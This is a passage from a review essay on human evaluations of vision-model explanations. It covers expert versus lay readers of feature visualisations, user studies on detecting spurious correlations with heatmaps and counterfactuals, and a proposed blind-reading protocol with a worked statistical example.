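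Scores also did not rise consistently with experience among the experts, although they should have if knowledge of feature visualisation helped. With synthetic images, they fell with experience in Experiment I but rose with it in Experiment II. With photographs, experts who had read about feature visualisation did best in both experiments, ahead of those who had used it. In Experiment I, scores differed between experience levels even when participants saw no reference images, where knowledge of the method could hardly have helped. This suggests that the differences between levels were mostly noise, as expected when some levels contained only one person. Computational neuroscientists did no better than experts from machine learning.

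### What the experiment could have missed

A result that is not significant does not show that two groups are equal. The experiment could have detected only a large difference, and the group sizes determine how large. With 10 and 13 people, the smallest difference that a standard test would find in 80% of experiments is

(2.08 + 0.86) × √(1/10 + 1/13) ≈ 1.2 standard deviations

The 2.08 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level with groups of this size, and the 0.86 raises the chance of crossing it to 80%. The standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within a group. If experts were ahead by 1.2 standard deviations, the average expert would outperform nearly nine out of ten lay participants. An advantage half as large would still matter, but an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect it.

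The F value of 0.6 and the square root in the formula above, 0.42, give an observed difference of √0.6 × 0.42, or about 0.33 standard deviations. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 standard deviations in favour of one group to 1.2 in favour of the other, so it includes zero as well as differences that most researchers would call large.

These units convert roughly to percentage points. Each participant completed 160 main trials and answered about 75% of them correctly. Over that many trials, chance alone would give people's scores a standard deviation of about three points (√(0.75 × 0.25 / 160) ≈ 0.034). The smallest difference the study could reliably detect was therefore around four points, or more if people also differed in ability. The study could easily have missed an expert advantage as large as the one in the HOG study.

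To detect a difference of half a standard deviation with the same reliability, researchers would need about 64 people in each group. To claim equality, they would also have to decide in advance which difference is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies below it.

Borowski and colleagues concluded that future studies may not have to rely on selected experts. This is reasonable for studies that compare two kinds of picture, since experts and lay people don't need to score the same as long as both groups do better with the same kind, as they did here. The result gives much less support for using lay people to study how much a specialist can learn from a visualisation.

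The occlusion study by Zimmermann and colleagues provides a second, weaker comparison. Its two first authors scored one to six points higher than the crowd workers, which could be due to knowledge, effort or practice. Together, these three factors added at most six points, but that is not negligible in this task, because reference images raised crowd workers' scores by only about seven points.

### What matching demands

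The two-image task may not require expert knowledge. A participant has to see what nine images have in common and find it in one of two photographs. Borowski and colleagues asked participants how they did this, and the participants mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small objects. Anyone with normal eyesight has practised noticing these since childhood, so a degree in machine learning adds little to the skill.

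The design also gave lay participants 160 trials in which they could learn any knowledge about reading these images that experts already had. After each trial, the screen showed which photograph was correct, and lay participants in particular said that this helped them learn new strategies. Scores from the first few trials, or from a version without feedback, would better test what participants already knew.

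People can evidently also choose correctly without a clear idea of what the unit responds to, by matching images on a resemblance that even specialists find hard to put into words. The researchers looked through the images themselves and wrote that they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, for reasons "unclear to us". They knew more about these images than any participant, yet in those cases they could not say what the images had in common.

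The occlusion study contains one hint that familiarity with synthetic images could matter. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much participants agreed on individual trials, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement never exceeded 0.40 and was relatively low among people who saw synthetic images. The researchers suggest that people use photographs more consistently because photographs are more familiar. If so, someone who has looked at thousands of feature visualisations might read them more consistently than a beginner. Testing this would require a group of experienced viewers who had not designed the experiment.

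### Where knowledge could make a difference

Experts may have skills that neither the HOG study nor the two experiments on units scored. Suppose the synthetic image for the dog unit shows several eyes covered by a fine grid. In the matching task, experts and lay people would both ignore the grid and choose the photograph of a dog. But if asked to describe what the unit responds to, a lay person might mention the grid, while an expert might recognise it as a by-product of the optimisation. An expert should also know what a saliency map leaves out. Someone who has seen units respond to texture would be more likely to suspect that the dog unit responds to fur, and to propose testing it with a photograph of a fur coat.

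Evidence from other kinds of explanation is mixed. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a 2023 study by Zöller and others on software that builds machine learning models automatically. Of its 36 participants, who had varied expertise, only the machine learning experts came to understand the learning process better. This fits the idea that expertise helps people understand explanations of how a model works, since someone who doesn't know what training involves has little knowledge to relate an explanation to.

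Technical knowledge doesn't reliably make people cautious. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI perceived several types of explanation. Both groups placed unwarranted faith in numbers. Even experts who know that explanations can mislead may trust one that looks precise.

Developers often write explanations that only colleagues could follow. In an experiment described in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers designed explanations for end users under a policy that required plain language. The researchers judged 88% of the results likely to be inscrutable without machine learning expertise. Almost half of the explanations of individual predictions included images with highlighted areas but did not say what the highlighting meant, which an expert can supply from memory. However, the 88% is the researchers'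 own estimate, since they did not give the explanations to lay readers, and the results of Borowski and colleagues show that such expectations can be wrong.

### Technical knowledge and knowledge of the subject

"Expert" can also mean someone who knows the subject of the pictures, such as a birdwatcher looking at a bird classifier. Two studies separated this knowledge from technical training.

Bobek, Rak and colleagues interviewed 13 mushroom experts and 26 students for *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024). Some of the students had a technical background, and the others came from the social sciences and humanities. The model classified mushrooms as edible or not from a table of their features, so the explanations were charts and rules instead of images of what a network had learned. Participants thought aloud while looking through slides of these explanations.

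Technical students rated the explanations as fairly understandable but hard to interpret, while the other students found them rather incomprehensible. The mushroom experts also rated them as fairly understandable, but often did not interpret them. Sometimes they talked about the biology of mushrooms instead, and sometimes they could not follow the chart. In other cases they rejected the chart because they thought a mushroom's toxicity depends on its species and the features shown were no use for identifying the species.

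These experts noticed flaws in the data that few students looked for, and about three-quarters of them guessed how the model worked or how better data could improve it. But according to Bobek and colleagues, they made little effort to understand how the model had reached its results. They used the explanations to judge the data against what they knew about mushrooms. The students got stuck on the charts and did not relate them to real mushrooms. Skill in reading graphics made no significant difference to how well students interpreted the explanations.

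The study describes in detail how people approach an explanation, but it can't show which group understood more, because it relied on interviews and ratings and did not score people on correct predictions. The researchers categorised methods of analysis, including guesses about the model, only for the experts, so it is unclear how often students made similar guesses. Some students may also have been reluctant to criticise what they saw because teachers interviewed them.

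*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations of a model that classifies images of birds. The study recruited 24 people, six for each combination of high or low experience with machine learning and with birdwatching. Having taken a machine learning course was enough to count as high experience. Participants looked at heatmaps, bar charts of named concepts such as "wings", and matching image patches. Some versions were interactive, including one that let participants edit the bird, for example by changing the colour of its wing, and watch the explanation change.

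Twelve of the 24 participants found this editing tool confusing, including five of the six with little experience in either field. This may reflect their inexperience, but with groups this small it could also have arisen by chance. If background made no difference, at least five of those six would still be among the twelve about 8% of the time, and the chance of seeing such a result in at least one of the four groups is higher. The counts also depend on what people happened to say in interviews, where a confident person may not admit to being confused.

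Experience with machine learning did not prevent basic misunderstandings. The ordinary concept charts crossed out any concept missing from the photograph, which confused 16 participants. Only 12 people had little machine learning experience, so at least four of the confused participants had more. One participant with high experience in both fields understood the crossing-out only after editing the bird. Experts can evidently fail to recognise a convention that a picture's designers find obvious, as with the HOG glyph.

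Panigrahi and colleagues asked participants to name the most and least important parts of each bird according to the explanation, but they do not compare the groups' accuracy. They also used mock-ups to control what each explanation looked like. The study therefore shows how people handle the format of an explanation, but it can't show who understands a real model better.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

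No newer comparison repeats Borowski and colleagues' test with larger groups. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) describes a study in which 10 novices and 10 experts used a program that explains models through charts, to measure how usable the program was and how satisfied people were with the explanations. Groups this small can reliably reveal only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so even a sizeable effect of expertise could go undetected.

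*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had a much larger expert group of 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. They rated saliency maps from three versions of a model on whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They didn't know which version had produced which map. The study shows that recruiting dozens of specialists is feasible. But it can't show whether their experience affected the ratings, because there was no lay group, or whether they understood the model, because the questions had no right answers.

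*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports separate lay and expert studies of explanations for skin disease predictions. Lay participants who saw saliency maps with named concepts gave an average rating of 4 to the statement that they had not needed support to understand the explanations. This rating shows that they felt able to manage alone, but they could still have misread the map.

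Ratings also provide the clearest recent sign that experience matters. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 128 people looked at explanations from five methods, including saliency maps, with and without commentary written by a language model. The commentary raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and the increase was largest for people with the least previous exposure to explanation methods. It may have told them things experienced participants already knew, such as how to read the colours on a chart. Experienced participants may also have given higher ratings from the start, leaving less room for an increase.

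## Whether explanations help people find a model's faults

People can rate an explanation as clear and trustworthy even when the model behind it is broken. One of the main purposes of explanation methods is to help developers notice such faults. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020), a paper on evaluating explanations, describes debugging as looking for flaws in a model or its training data in order to correct them. Testing people on this task comes close to the evaluation with real users and real tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend.

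Suppose nearly every Labrador in a set of training photographs stands on grass. A classifier may learn to look for grass and then miss a Labrador on a beach. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, because grass appears with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with being a Labrador. An experimenter can plant this fault by putting every Labrador on grass, then paste grass behind other breeds to check that the network has learned it. The experimenter then knows what the fault is without relying on the explanation method under test.

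Finding this fault is harder than matching photographs. A participant can choose the right photograph for the wrong reason, but to find the fault they have to think of the lawn as a possible cause, separate it from everything else in the picture and decide that the model shouldn't be using it. They also may not know that there is a fault.

### Two invented animals

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation methods reveal a model's biases better than looking at its predictions does. They wrote a program that draws two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, so that no participant could rely on prior knowledge. Both animals consist of eight blocks, but one pair of legs is closer to the body in Peeky than in Stretchy. In a narrow range of leg positions in between, the two animals are equally likely, so the legs can't be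 used to tell them apart.

The researchers planted two biases. In the ambiguous range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour could help the network tell them apart. Outside that range, most Peekies had cubic blocks and most Stretchies had rounder ones. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

A network may not learn every bias in its data, so Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time and measured the effect on the network's score. They recorded how often the prediction flipped and calculated R², the share of variation in the score that a straight-line relationship with the attribute explains.

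| Attribute | Predictions that flipped | R² | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 0.933 | Relevant |
| Colour of the animal | 7.1% | 0.751 | Relevant |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.307 | Relevant |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 | Irrelevant |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.000 | Irrelevant |

Changing the posture flipped almost as many predictions as changing the shape of the blocks, but shape moved the score in a fairly consistent direction, while posture and background moved it at random. It is sensible to define relevance as a consistent effect on the score, but a participant who called the background relevant was not entirely wrong, since changing it also moved the score.

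Participants saw 50 images in one of three formats. The first group, the baseline, saw a plain grid of images sorted into five columns, from those the network classified as Peekies with high certainty to those it classified as Stretchies with high certainty. The second group saw counterfactual images, where each row showed an animal changing step by step as the network's score moved from one answer towards the other. The third group saw concepts, which were sets of images whose highlighted regions shared an automatically discovered pattern of network activity.

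The counterfactual images came directly from the classifier, which could run backwards. It converted an image x into a list of numbers z and calculated its score as wᵀz + b, where w and b are learned. To produce a counterfactual image, the researchers shifted z along w and converted the result back into an image:

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

Here φ⁻¹ is the network run in reverse, and α sets the size of the shift. The score changes by exactly αwᵀw. If the network relies on colour, the animal should gradually change colour along the row.

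The researchers preregistered two predictions. They expected counterfactual images to do better than the grid because the images show relevant attributes changing. They expected concepts to do worse than the grid because highlighting a block can't show whether its colour or its shape matters.

In a first study of 50 people, only 49% of the 43 participants analysed judged colour correctly, which confirmed that the grid left room for improvement. For the main study, the researchers recruited 240 people with academic degrees through Prolific and trained them with videos and comprehension tests. Participants marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant, so guessing would give 50% correct answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the 192 people whose data the researchers kept.

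| Attribute | Grid (71 people) | Counterfactual images (62) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour of the animal | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Shape of the blocks | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background colour | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Average | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

The prediction about concepts was correct. Participants who saw concepts scored below the 60% they would have got by calling everything relevant. Many participants expected the method to highlight a relevant feature completely and in every image. The concepts may also have been poor, because even the five that the researchers selected correlated only weakly with the network's score (0.21 to 0.34).

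Counterfactual images did not significantly beat the grid overall (p = 0.44). They did help people find the colour bias, which was the hardest to see in the grid. An engineer might value that more than a higher average. But they also led more people to suspect the background. A separate network showed that the background did change slightly along the rows, by about a tenth as much as the animal's colour. Of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that the background mattered. The researchers did not preregister the comparisons for single attributes, but they did correct them for multiple testing.

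Even the small overall advantage of counterfactual images is doubtful. The researchers excluded people whose written answers suggested a serious misunderstanding, which removed 18 of the 80 participants shown counterfactual images but only 9 of the 80 shown the grid. If the counterfactual images caused some of those misunderstandings, the exclusions made them look more helpful than they were.

The written answers also suggest where training could help. Many participants assumed that a relevant colour would separate the two animals perfectly, and most of those who did missed the colour bias. People who are used to statistics should be less likely to make this mistake, but they would also learn more from the plain grid.

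### Anticipating real mistakes

Two studies from 2020 used classifiers' own mistakes instead of planting faults. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background, though not necessarily in machine learning, to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse for each of 14 new photographs. Participants first saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, and half also saw saliency maps for them.

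Participants with saliency maps answered 60.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). Showing the network's numerical scores made no significant difference. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, and missed it in the other four. Someone who always answered "yes" would therefore have scored 71%, more than either group. Participants didn't know this mix, but a score above 50% is still weak evidence of understanding.

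Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's mistakes. Across both groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct results, 46.9% of its false reports and 36.7% of its misses. In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give 49.2% for false reports and 43.8% for misses, which fits the first set of figures if these describe only the group with saliency maps. In that case, people without the maps predicted about 30% of the misses, so the maps helped almost entirely with predicting the network's mistakes. This result is tentative because it depends on eight photographs, and the researchers warn that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about separate types of result.

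The saliency maps clearly changed what people paid attention to. When participants listed what they thought the network responded to, parts such as ears and legs made up 83.9% of the features named by people who had seen the maps and 54.6% of those named by people who had not. People without maps more often mentioned general properties such as background and colour. A saliency map can't easily show that a photograph is too dark, so it may draw attention away from causes like that.

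*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) reports a study of 150 crowd workers. They saw a misclassified photograph with its correct label and guessed which of five labels the network had given it. Some also saw five heatmaps produced by three methods.

The heatmaps made people less accurate. In the first experiment, they scored 73% with heatmaps and 81% without. In the second, which used the same 200 photographs in both conditions and separate groups of workers, they scored 63% with heatmaps and 73% without. The "roughly 10%" in the paper's summary refers to these differences of eight and ten percentage points.

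People could do well without an explanation because four of the five options were labels drawn at random from ImageNet. If a network had mistaken a Labrador for another breed, that breed would usually stand out among the random labels. The heatmaps lowered scores most where this kind of common sense works best. When the network had confused two things that look alike, people scored 66% with heatmaps and 84% without. They also did worse with heatmaps (41% against 59%) when the network had apparently relied on the surroundings, as in the example of the lawn, although the second experiment had only 18 photographs of this kind. Participants saw all five heatmaps together, so the study can't show which one lowered their scores.

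### Deciding whether to release a model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs, the model's labels and heatmaps from one of three methods, then rated whether the model was ready to sell on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

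The researchers used five conditions. In one, the model worked normally. They trained a second model with random labels and scrambled the last layer of a third. In another condition, they tested a working model on dog breeds it had not been trained on. They also trained a model on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees.

Participants rejected the models that gave wrong labels, mainly citing the labels and seldom the heatmaps. Anyone who knows what a beagle looks like can spot a wrong label without a heatmap. The model with the background fault was the important test because such a model can give correct labels for the wrong reason. With two of the heatmap methods, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for the normal model. With the third method, integrated gradients, both medians were 3.

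Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify defective models using heatmaps, but this understates how well two of the methods worked. Participants who saw SmoothGrad, which averages heatmaps over noisy copies of a photograph, gave the normal model an average rating of 3.77 and the background model 1.98. Those who saw integrated gradients gave them 2.81 and 3.05. Both groups rated the same models, so the heatmaps must have influenced the ratings. However, no group judged the models without heatmaps, so we can't tell from the study how many people would have noticed the repeated backgrounds without them.

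Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added such a group and made the faults less obvious. They planted a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training photographs of one class. To confirm that a model relied on this signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the affected class.

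The user study had 200 participants, of whom 30 were machine learning researchers and 21 were practitioners. About half had never trained a model. Only some participants were told about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept chosen by the user, and a method that lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

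| Explanation | Uninformed: normal model | Uninformed: faulty model | Informed: normal model | Informed: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only informed participants with TCAV rated the faulty model below the midpoint, and the researchers conclude that no method worked for people who didn't know what to look for. The medians suggest that the explanations may have raised some doubt, but not enough for most people to reject the model. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, uninformed participants rated the faulty model one point lower than the normal one, while those without explanations rated both the same. Telling participants about the signals lowered the TCAV ratings of both models by a point, so the gap stayed the same.

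The heatmaps gave them good reason to be unsure. For the dog classifiers, the researchers compared SmoothGrad's heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a scale on which 1 means identical. The faulty model scored 0.76, and a normal model that ignored the tag scored 0.73. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could therefore hardly tell whether the model relied on it. TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but it tests only the concepts a user thinks of, so an engineer who has never suspected hospital tags won't test for them.

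Asking people whether a model is ready for release also measures more than whether they found a fault. When Sixt and colleagues asked this in pilot studies, people approved models they knew were biased. Someone who gives a rating of 3 might have missed the tag, or might have seen it and considered it harmless.

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) more clearly separates noticing a problem from acting on it. Chu, Roy and Andreas asked 1,058 crowd workers to guess people's ages from photographs with the help of a model's predictions. Some participants saw the model's real saliency maps. Others saw maps from a second model that had learned to use the background, or random maps that ignored the face. The predictions always came from the same good model.

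Misleading maps did not significantly reduce people's reliance on the predictions. Participants rated the real maps 5.4 out of 7 for clarity and reasonableness, and the random ones 4.7. One person described the highlighted areas as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Others noticed the problem but followed the predictions because the ages seemed about right. This was reasonable because the predictions were in fact good, but it would be dangerous with a model whose predictions look right until the background changes.

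### Practitioners at work

In these studies, participants could only look at what the researchers chose to show them. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification in Computer Vision Models?*, gave 18 machine learning practitioners a much fuller set of tools. Six had little or no experience of building computer vision models, five had less than four years and seven had more.

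Each participant spent an hour examining a classifier for ten species of bird, supposedly left behind by an intern. The researchers had planted several faults. For example, every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker included a cactus, so the classifier relied on the cactus to identify the bird. It recognised pine grosbeaks by the red plumage of the males and missed the yellow females. Participants could see the classifier's errors for each pair of species, browse photographs and saliency maps, and read what an expert would look for in each bird. They could also search for features such as "cactus" and see how often the classifier had used them.

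Two-thirds of the participants succeeded. On average, they found 3.5 faults with suitable corrections, and the most successful found seven. The researchers gave a full point for identifying a fault and proposing a suitable correction, and half a point for the fault alone. This is the most encouraging result among these studies, but it came partly from prompting. After participants had explored freely, the researchers discussed four particular failures with them. Without prompting, participants started from wrong labels, like the testers in the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues. They did not think to look for faults behind correct predictions, such as the model recognising hooded mergansers by the water around them.

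Experience generally helped participants find faults. Those with no background in computer vision who found fewer than two faults did not know where to start. But three of the most experienced participants also found fewer than two, because they did not want to search for faults by examining the network's features. The researchers left these three out of their plots. With groups of five to seven people, leaving them out makes the advantage of experience look more consistent than it was.

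All 18 participants used the same tool, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the error table and the photographs. Someone who looked through the training pictures of Gila woodpeckers might have noticed the cacti without a saliency map. Balayn and colleagues report that some participants misread the explanations and identified wrong faults that fitted what they already believed.

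Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), found similar problems outside computer vision. They gave 11 data scientists at a technology company a model that predicted income from census data, with charts showing how each feature affected the prediction. The participants could also explore the data and the model. The researchers had built in six common problems. For one, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, so the age chart showed a sharp peak there.

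Participants found about 2.5 of the six problems on average, although the questions directed them to the affected features and any expression of doubt counted as success. Only four noticed the problem with age. One participant who saw the peak wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Several trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular.

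The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable but did not rate it as significantly less ready for use. Across all conditions, about two-thirds gave favourable ratings, often based on the accuracy figures and their own intuition. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model with nonsensical charts, which is one of the clearer signs that expertise can help.

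### Would more time and better tools help?

A practitioner could object that most of these experiments prevent experts from working as they normally do. In interviews for their 2022 study, Balayn and colleagues learned that developers compare error rates between classes, browse the data and check a suspicion against many photographs. An engineer who suspected that the classifier relied on the lawn could crop it out of some pictures and run the classifier again. This would take minutes and give stronger evidence than a heatmap. Participants who can only look at a few fixed images cannot run such a test.

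Low scores in a short experiment don't show that experts would miss the same faults at work. Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend studies lasting days or weeks, and *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from current evaluations might not apply to real work. In *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues studied how developers handle failures before a model is released, and called for better interfaces and specialised training.

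Papers on explanation methods often make a claim that short experiments can test fairly. They show a heatmap, describe what it reveals about the model, and present this as evidence that the method helps users detect unexpected behaviour. If it does, someone who sees the heatmap should be able to reach the same conclusion without a week of further tests. If they need those tests, the conclusion may come from the tests rather than the heatmap.

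Extra tools also help people who have no explanations. The grid used by Sixt and colleagues is just an orderly display of a model's predictions, and it did about as well as sophisticated counterfactual images. Balayn and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues tested people in conditions closer to normal work, but neither team compared them with people who had everything except the explanations. The objection is therefore a good reason not to underestimate experts, but it is not evidence that explanations help them find faults.

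More time would probably help experts most when nobody has told them what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to score methods on this. If an explanation contains the necessary information, an expert with enough time and data might find it. A high score would make a method worth testing on people, who could still overlook that information or explain it away, as the data scientist who saw the peak at age 38 did.

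Recent studies give little reason to expect that more accurate heatmaps would be enough to help people find a model's faults. In a 2026 experiment by Baer and colleagues, most people given perfectly accurate heatmaps still couldn't name the pattern behind the predictions. Letting people test their own ideas seems more promising. Panigrahi and colleagues studied a tool in 2025 that lets people do this by editing images of birds. But the study used mock-up explanations, so it couldn't test whether the tool helps people find a real fault.

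## How outside readers can overturn the authors' interpretation

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know in advance the correct reading of the explanation. For an ordinary unit, nobody knows the correct reading, and often the only interpretation on record is the authors' own, such as a caption stating that the unit detects dog faces. People who have not seen the caption can check it by saying what they see in the same picture. If most of them see something else, or nothing, the picture doesn't support the caption as well as the authors thought.

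### Why authors are poor judges of their own pictures

Authors who already believe that a unit detects dog faces will probably find a muzzle in a brown smear below two eyes, and they can't look at the picture without that belief. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), which presents its own methods for identifying what units respond to, acknowledges that assigning meaning to a unit is often subjective and depends on the observer.

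Authors also choose the examples. Even if every caption is right, hand-picked examples show the method at its best, and someone who wants to use it needs to know how it performs on a typical unit.

Authors may also tune the method until the pictures look right. The essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems compares this to a scientist who keeps changing an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant. In feature visualisation, the threshold is the researchers' own sense that an image is intelligible. Researchers in this field don't usually preregister their procedures, so readers can't tell how many versions the authors discarded. The tuning also removes fine patterns from the images, and the essay points out that nobody has conclusively shown that networks don't use these patterns in real photographs. The tuned images may therefore show only the most intelligible part of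 what a unit does.

Interpreting a picture produces a hypothesis, and authors who stop there treat it as a conclusion. Suppose a picture suggests that a unit in the network detects dogs. Finding that a few photographs of dogs activate the unit adds little, because the unit could still be doing something more complicated. It would be much better evidence if switching the unit off made the network worse at recognising dogs but not cars. Researchers who rely on intuition to choose methods, keeping those whose pictures make immediate sense, will also favour methods that explain simple mechanisms and may not help with complicated ones.

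However, authors sometimes judge their own work more harshly than outsiders do. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a classifier with a layer in which each neuron is meant to represent a named concept. Crowd workers judged whether neurons matched their descriptions. For the new classifier, 76.4% of raters agreed that they did, compared with 65.2% for a standard network. Four of the authors then did the same task blind, each rating 100 neurons from both models. They were more critical of both models than the crowd workers were, but they also preferred the new one, giving it an average score of 3.66 against 3.30 for the standard network. The blind design gave them little opportunity to favour their own model. But every rater saw the description, so the study can't show whether anyone would have thought of it unprompted.

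### A blind reading step by step

In a blind reading, people interpret a picture without knowing what its authors say it shows. A thorough version has seven steps:

1. The authors write down their interpretation of each unit, with a date, before anyone else sees the pictures. They also state what it rules out. "Dogs' eyes, but not muzzles or fur" is easier to test than "dogs".
2. They pick the units at random or by a rule they have fixed in advance, and add a few units whose meaning they already know for certain.
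3. They remove class names, captions and file names that could give the answer away.
4. Readers describe each unit in their own words and rate their confidence. They may also answer that they see no pattern.
5. Judges who took no part in the research compare each description with the authors' label and with several decoy labels, without knowing which is which.
6. Readers then choose from a list that contains the authors' label and the decoys.
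7. The researchers measure the unit's activation on new images for which the competing descriptions predict different responses.

Readers have to describe the pattern in their own words before they see the list, because once they have seen "dog's eye" among four options, they can't know what they would have written otherwise. They also need the option to say they see no pattern, since people who must write something will usually name the main object. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) used this option in a study of 72 people, who each answered 18 questions about sets of images that a model had grouped together. In one task, participants named the common concept in one or two words or wrote "no pattern". Such short answers are easy to compare but leave little room for distinctions such as "eyes, but only open ones". In another task,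 participants looked for the intruder among five images. This task has a right answer but doesn't require them to say what the other four images have in common.

Independent judges are necessary because authors may be too lenient when they compare readers' descriptions with their own labels. An author who hopes to confirm "dog face" may count "furry animal" as a match. Decoy labels show whether a description fits the authors' label better than it fits the alternatives. If judges accept "furry animal" as a match for "dog face" in 60% of cases and for the decoy "cat's ear" in 55%, the description hardly favours the authors' label.

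Görgün and colleagues could use a language model instead of judges in their description task because each image represented a whole class and the class name served as the correct answer. A unit inside the network has no class name to serve as the answer. If the authors' label is used instead, a high score shows only that readers agree with the authors.

### Nine readers out of twenty

Suppose that 20 readers look at pictures of the dog unit and then choose from four labels: "dog's face", which is the authors' interpretation, "dog's eye", "fur" and "grass". Nine choose "dog's face". If everyone had guessed, five would have done so on average, and the probability of nine or more would be

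P(X ≥ 9) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.04, summed over k from 9 to 20

The authors could report that readers chose their label significantly more often than chance (one-sided p ≈ 0.04), but not that readers generally agreed with them, because 11 of the 20 chose something else.

Some of the nine readers who answered correctly probably guessed. If a share s of readers recognised the face and the rest picked at random, the expected proportion of correct answers would be s + 0.25(1 − s). Setting this equal to 9/20 gives s ≈ 0.27, or about five readers. The other four correct answers would be luck. The 95% interval for the true rate of correct answers is also wide, from about 23% to 68%. By the same one-sided test, 15 of 20 readers would have to choose the label to show that more than half of such readers would do so.

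The other 11 readers' answers matter as much as those of the nine who chose the authors' label. If the 11 divided evenly among the decoys, the picture is probably ambiguous. If ten of them chose "dog's eye", that decoy got more votes than the authors' label and would have a lower p-value (about 0.01). The authors should then take the rival interpretation seriously, although the vote doesn't prove it.

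An implausible decoy can make the label look better than it is. If no reader would ever pick "grass" for a picture full of eyes and fur, readers are choosing among only three labels. Guessing would then yield almost seven correct answers on average, and nine or more would occur by chance about 19% of the time. Decoys should therefore include the interpretations a sceptical colleague would propose.

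Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) ran a study close to this example in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*. Their new program names sparse autoencoder features by matching words to small regions of images. The older CLIP-Dissect matches words to whole images, so it might call a feature that responds to licence plates "car". For 15 features that the two programs had named differently, 32 participants saw the five images that activated the feature most strongly, with the active regions highlighted. They chose between the new program's label, the CLIP-Dissect label, a random label and "None of the above".

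Participants preferred the new labels. They could also reject every label, which is a strength of the design because it let them say that both programs were wrong. But a random label is easy to dismiss, so the choice was mostly between two candidates. The question also asked which label best described the highlighted regions, which is what the new program was built to do. That is a fair criterion for a feature that is active in a small area, but it doesn't test whether the label predicts when the feature will be active.

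*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that this limitation applies to perhaps the most common type of human evaluation, in which raters see strongly activating images and say whether a label fits them. Their answers measure only recall, the share of strongly activating images that fit the label. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 photographs of dogs, and the dog unit responds strongly only to the 100 with clearly visible eyes. The label "dog" fits all 100, so its recall is 100%. But only 100 of the 1,000 photographs that fit the label strongly activate the unit, so its precision is 10%. Raters who saw the top nine photographs would all accept "dog" because they wouldn't see the 900 dog photographs that fail to strongly activate the unit.

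### What surprised the researchers

The best documented reversals concern researchers' expectations about a method rather than the label of a particular unit. Borowski and colleagues compared synthetic images with natural exemplars, photographs "originally intended to be a baseline". Their participants had no reason to defend either kind of picture, and the researchers report being surprised that the photographs helped participants more.

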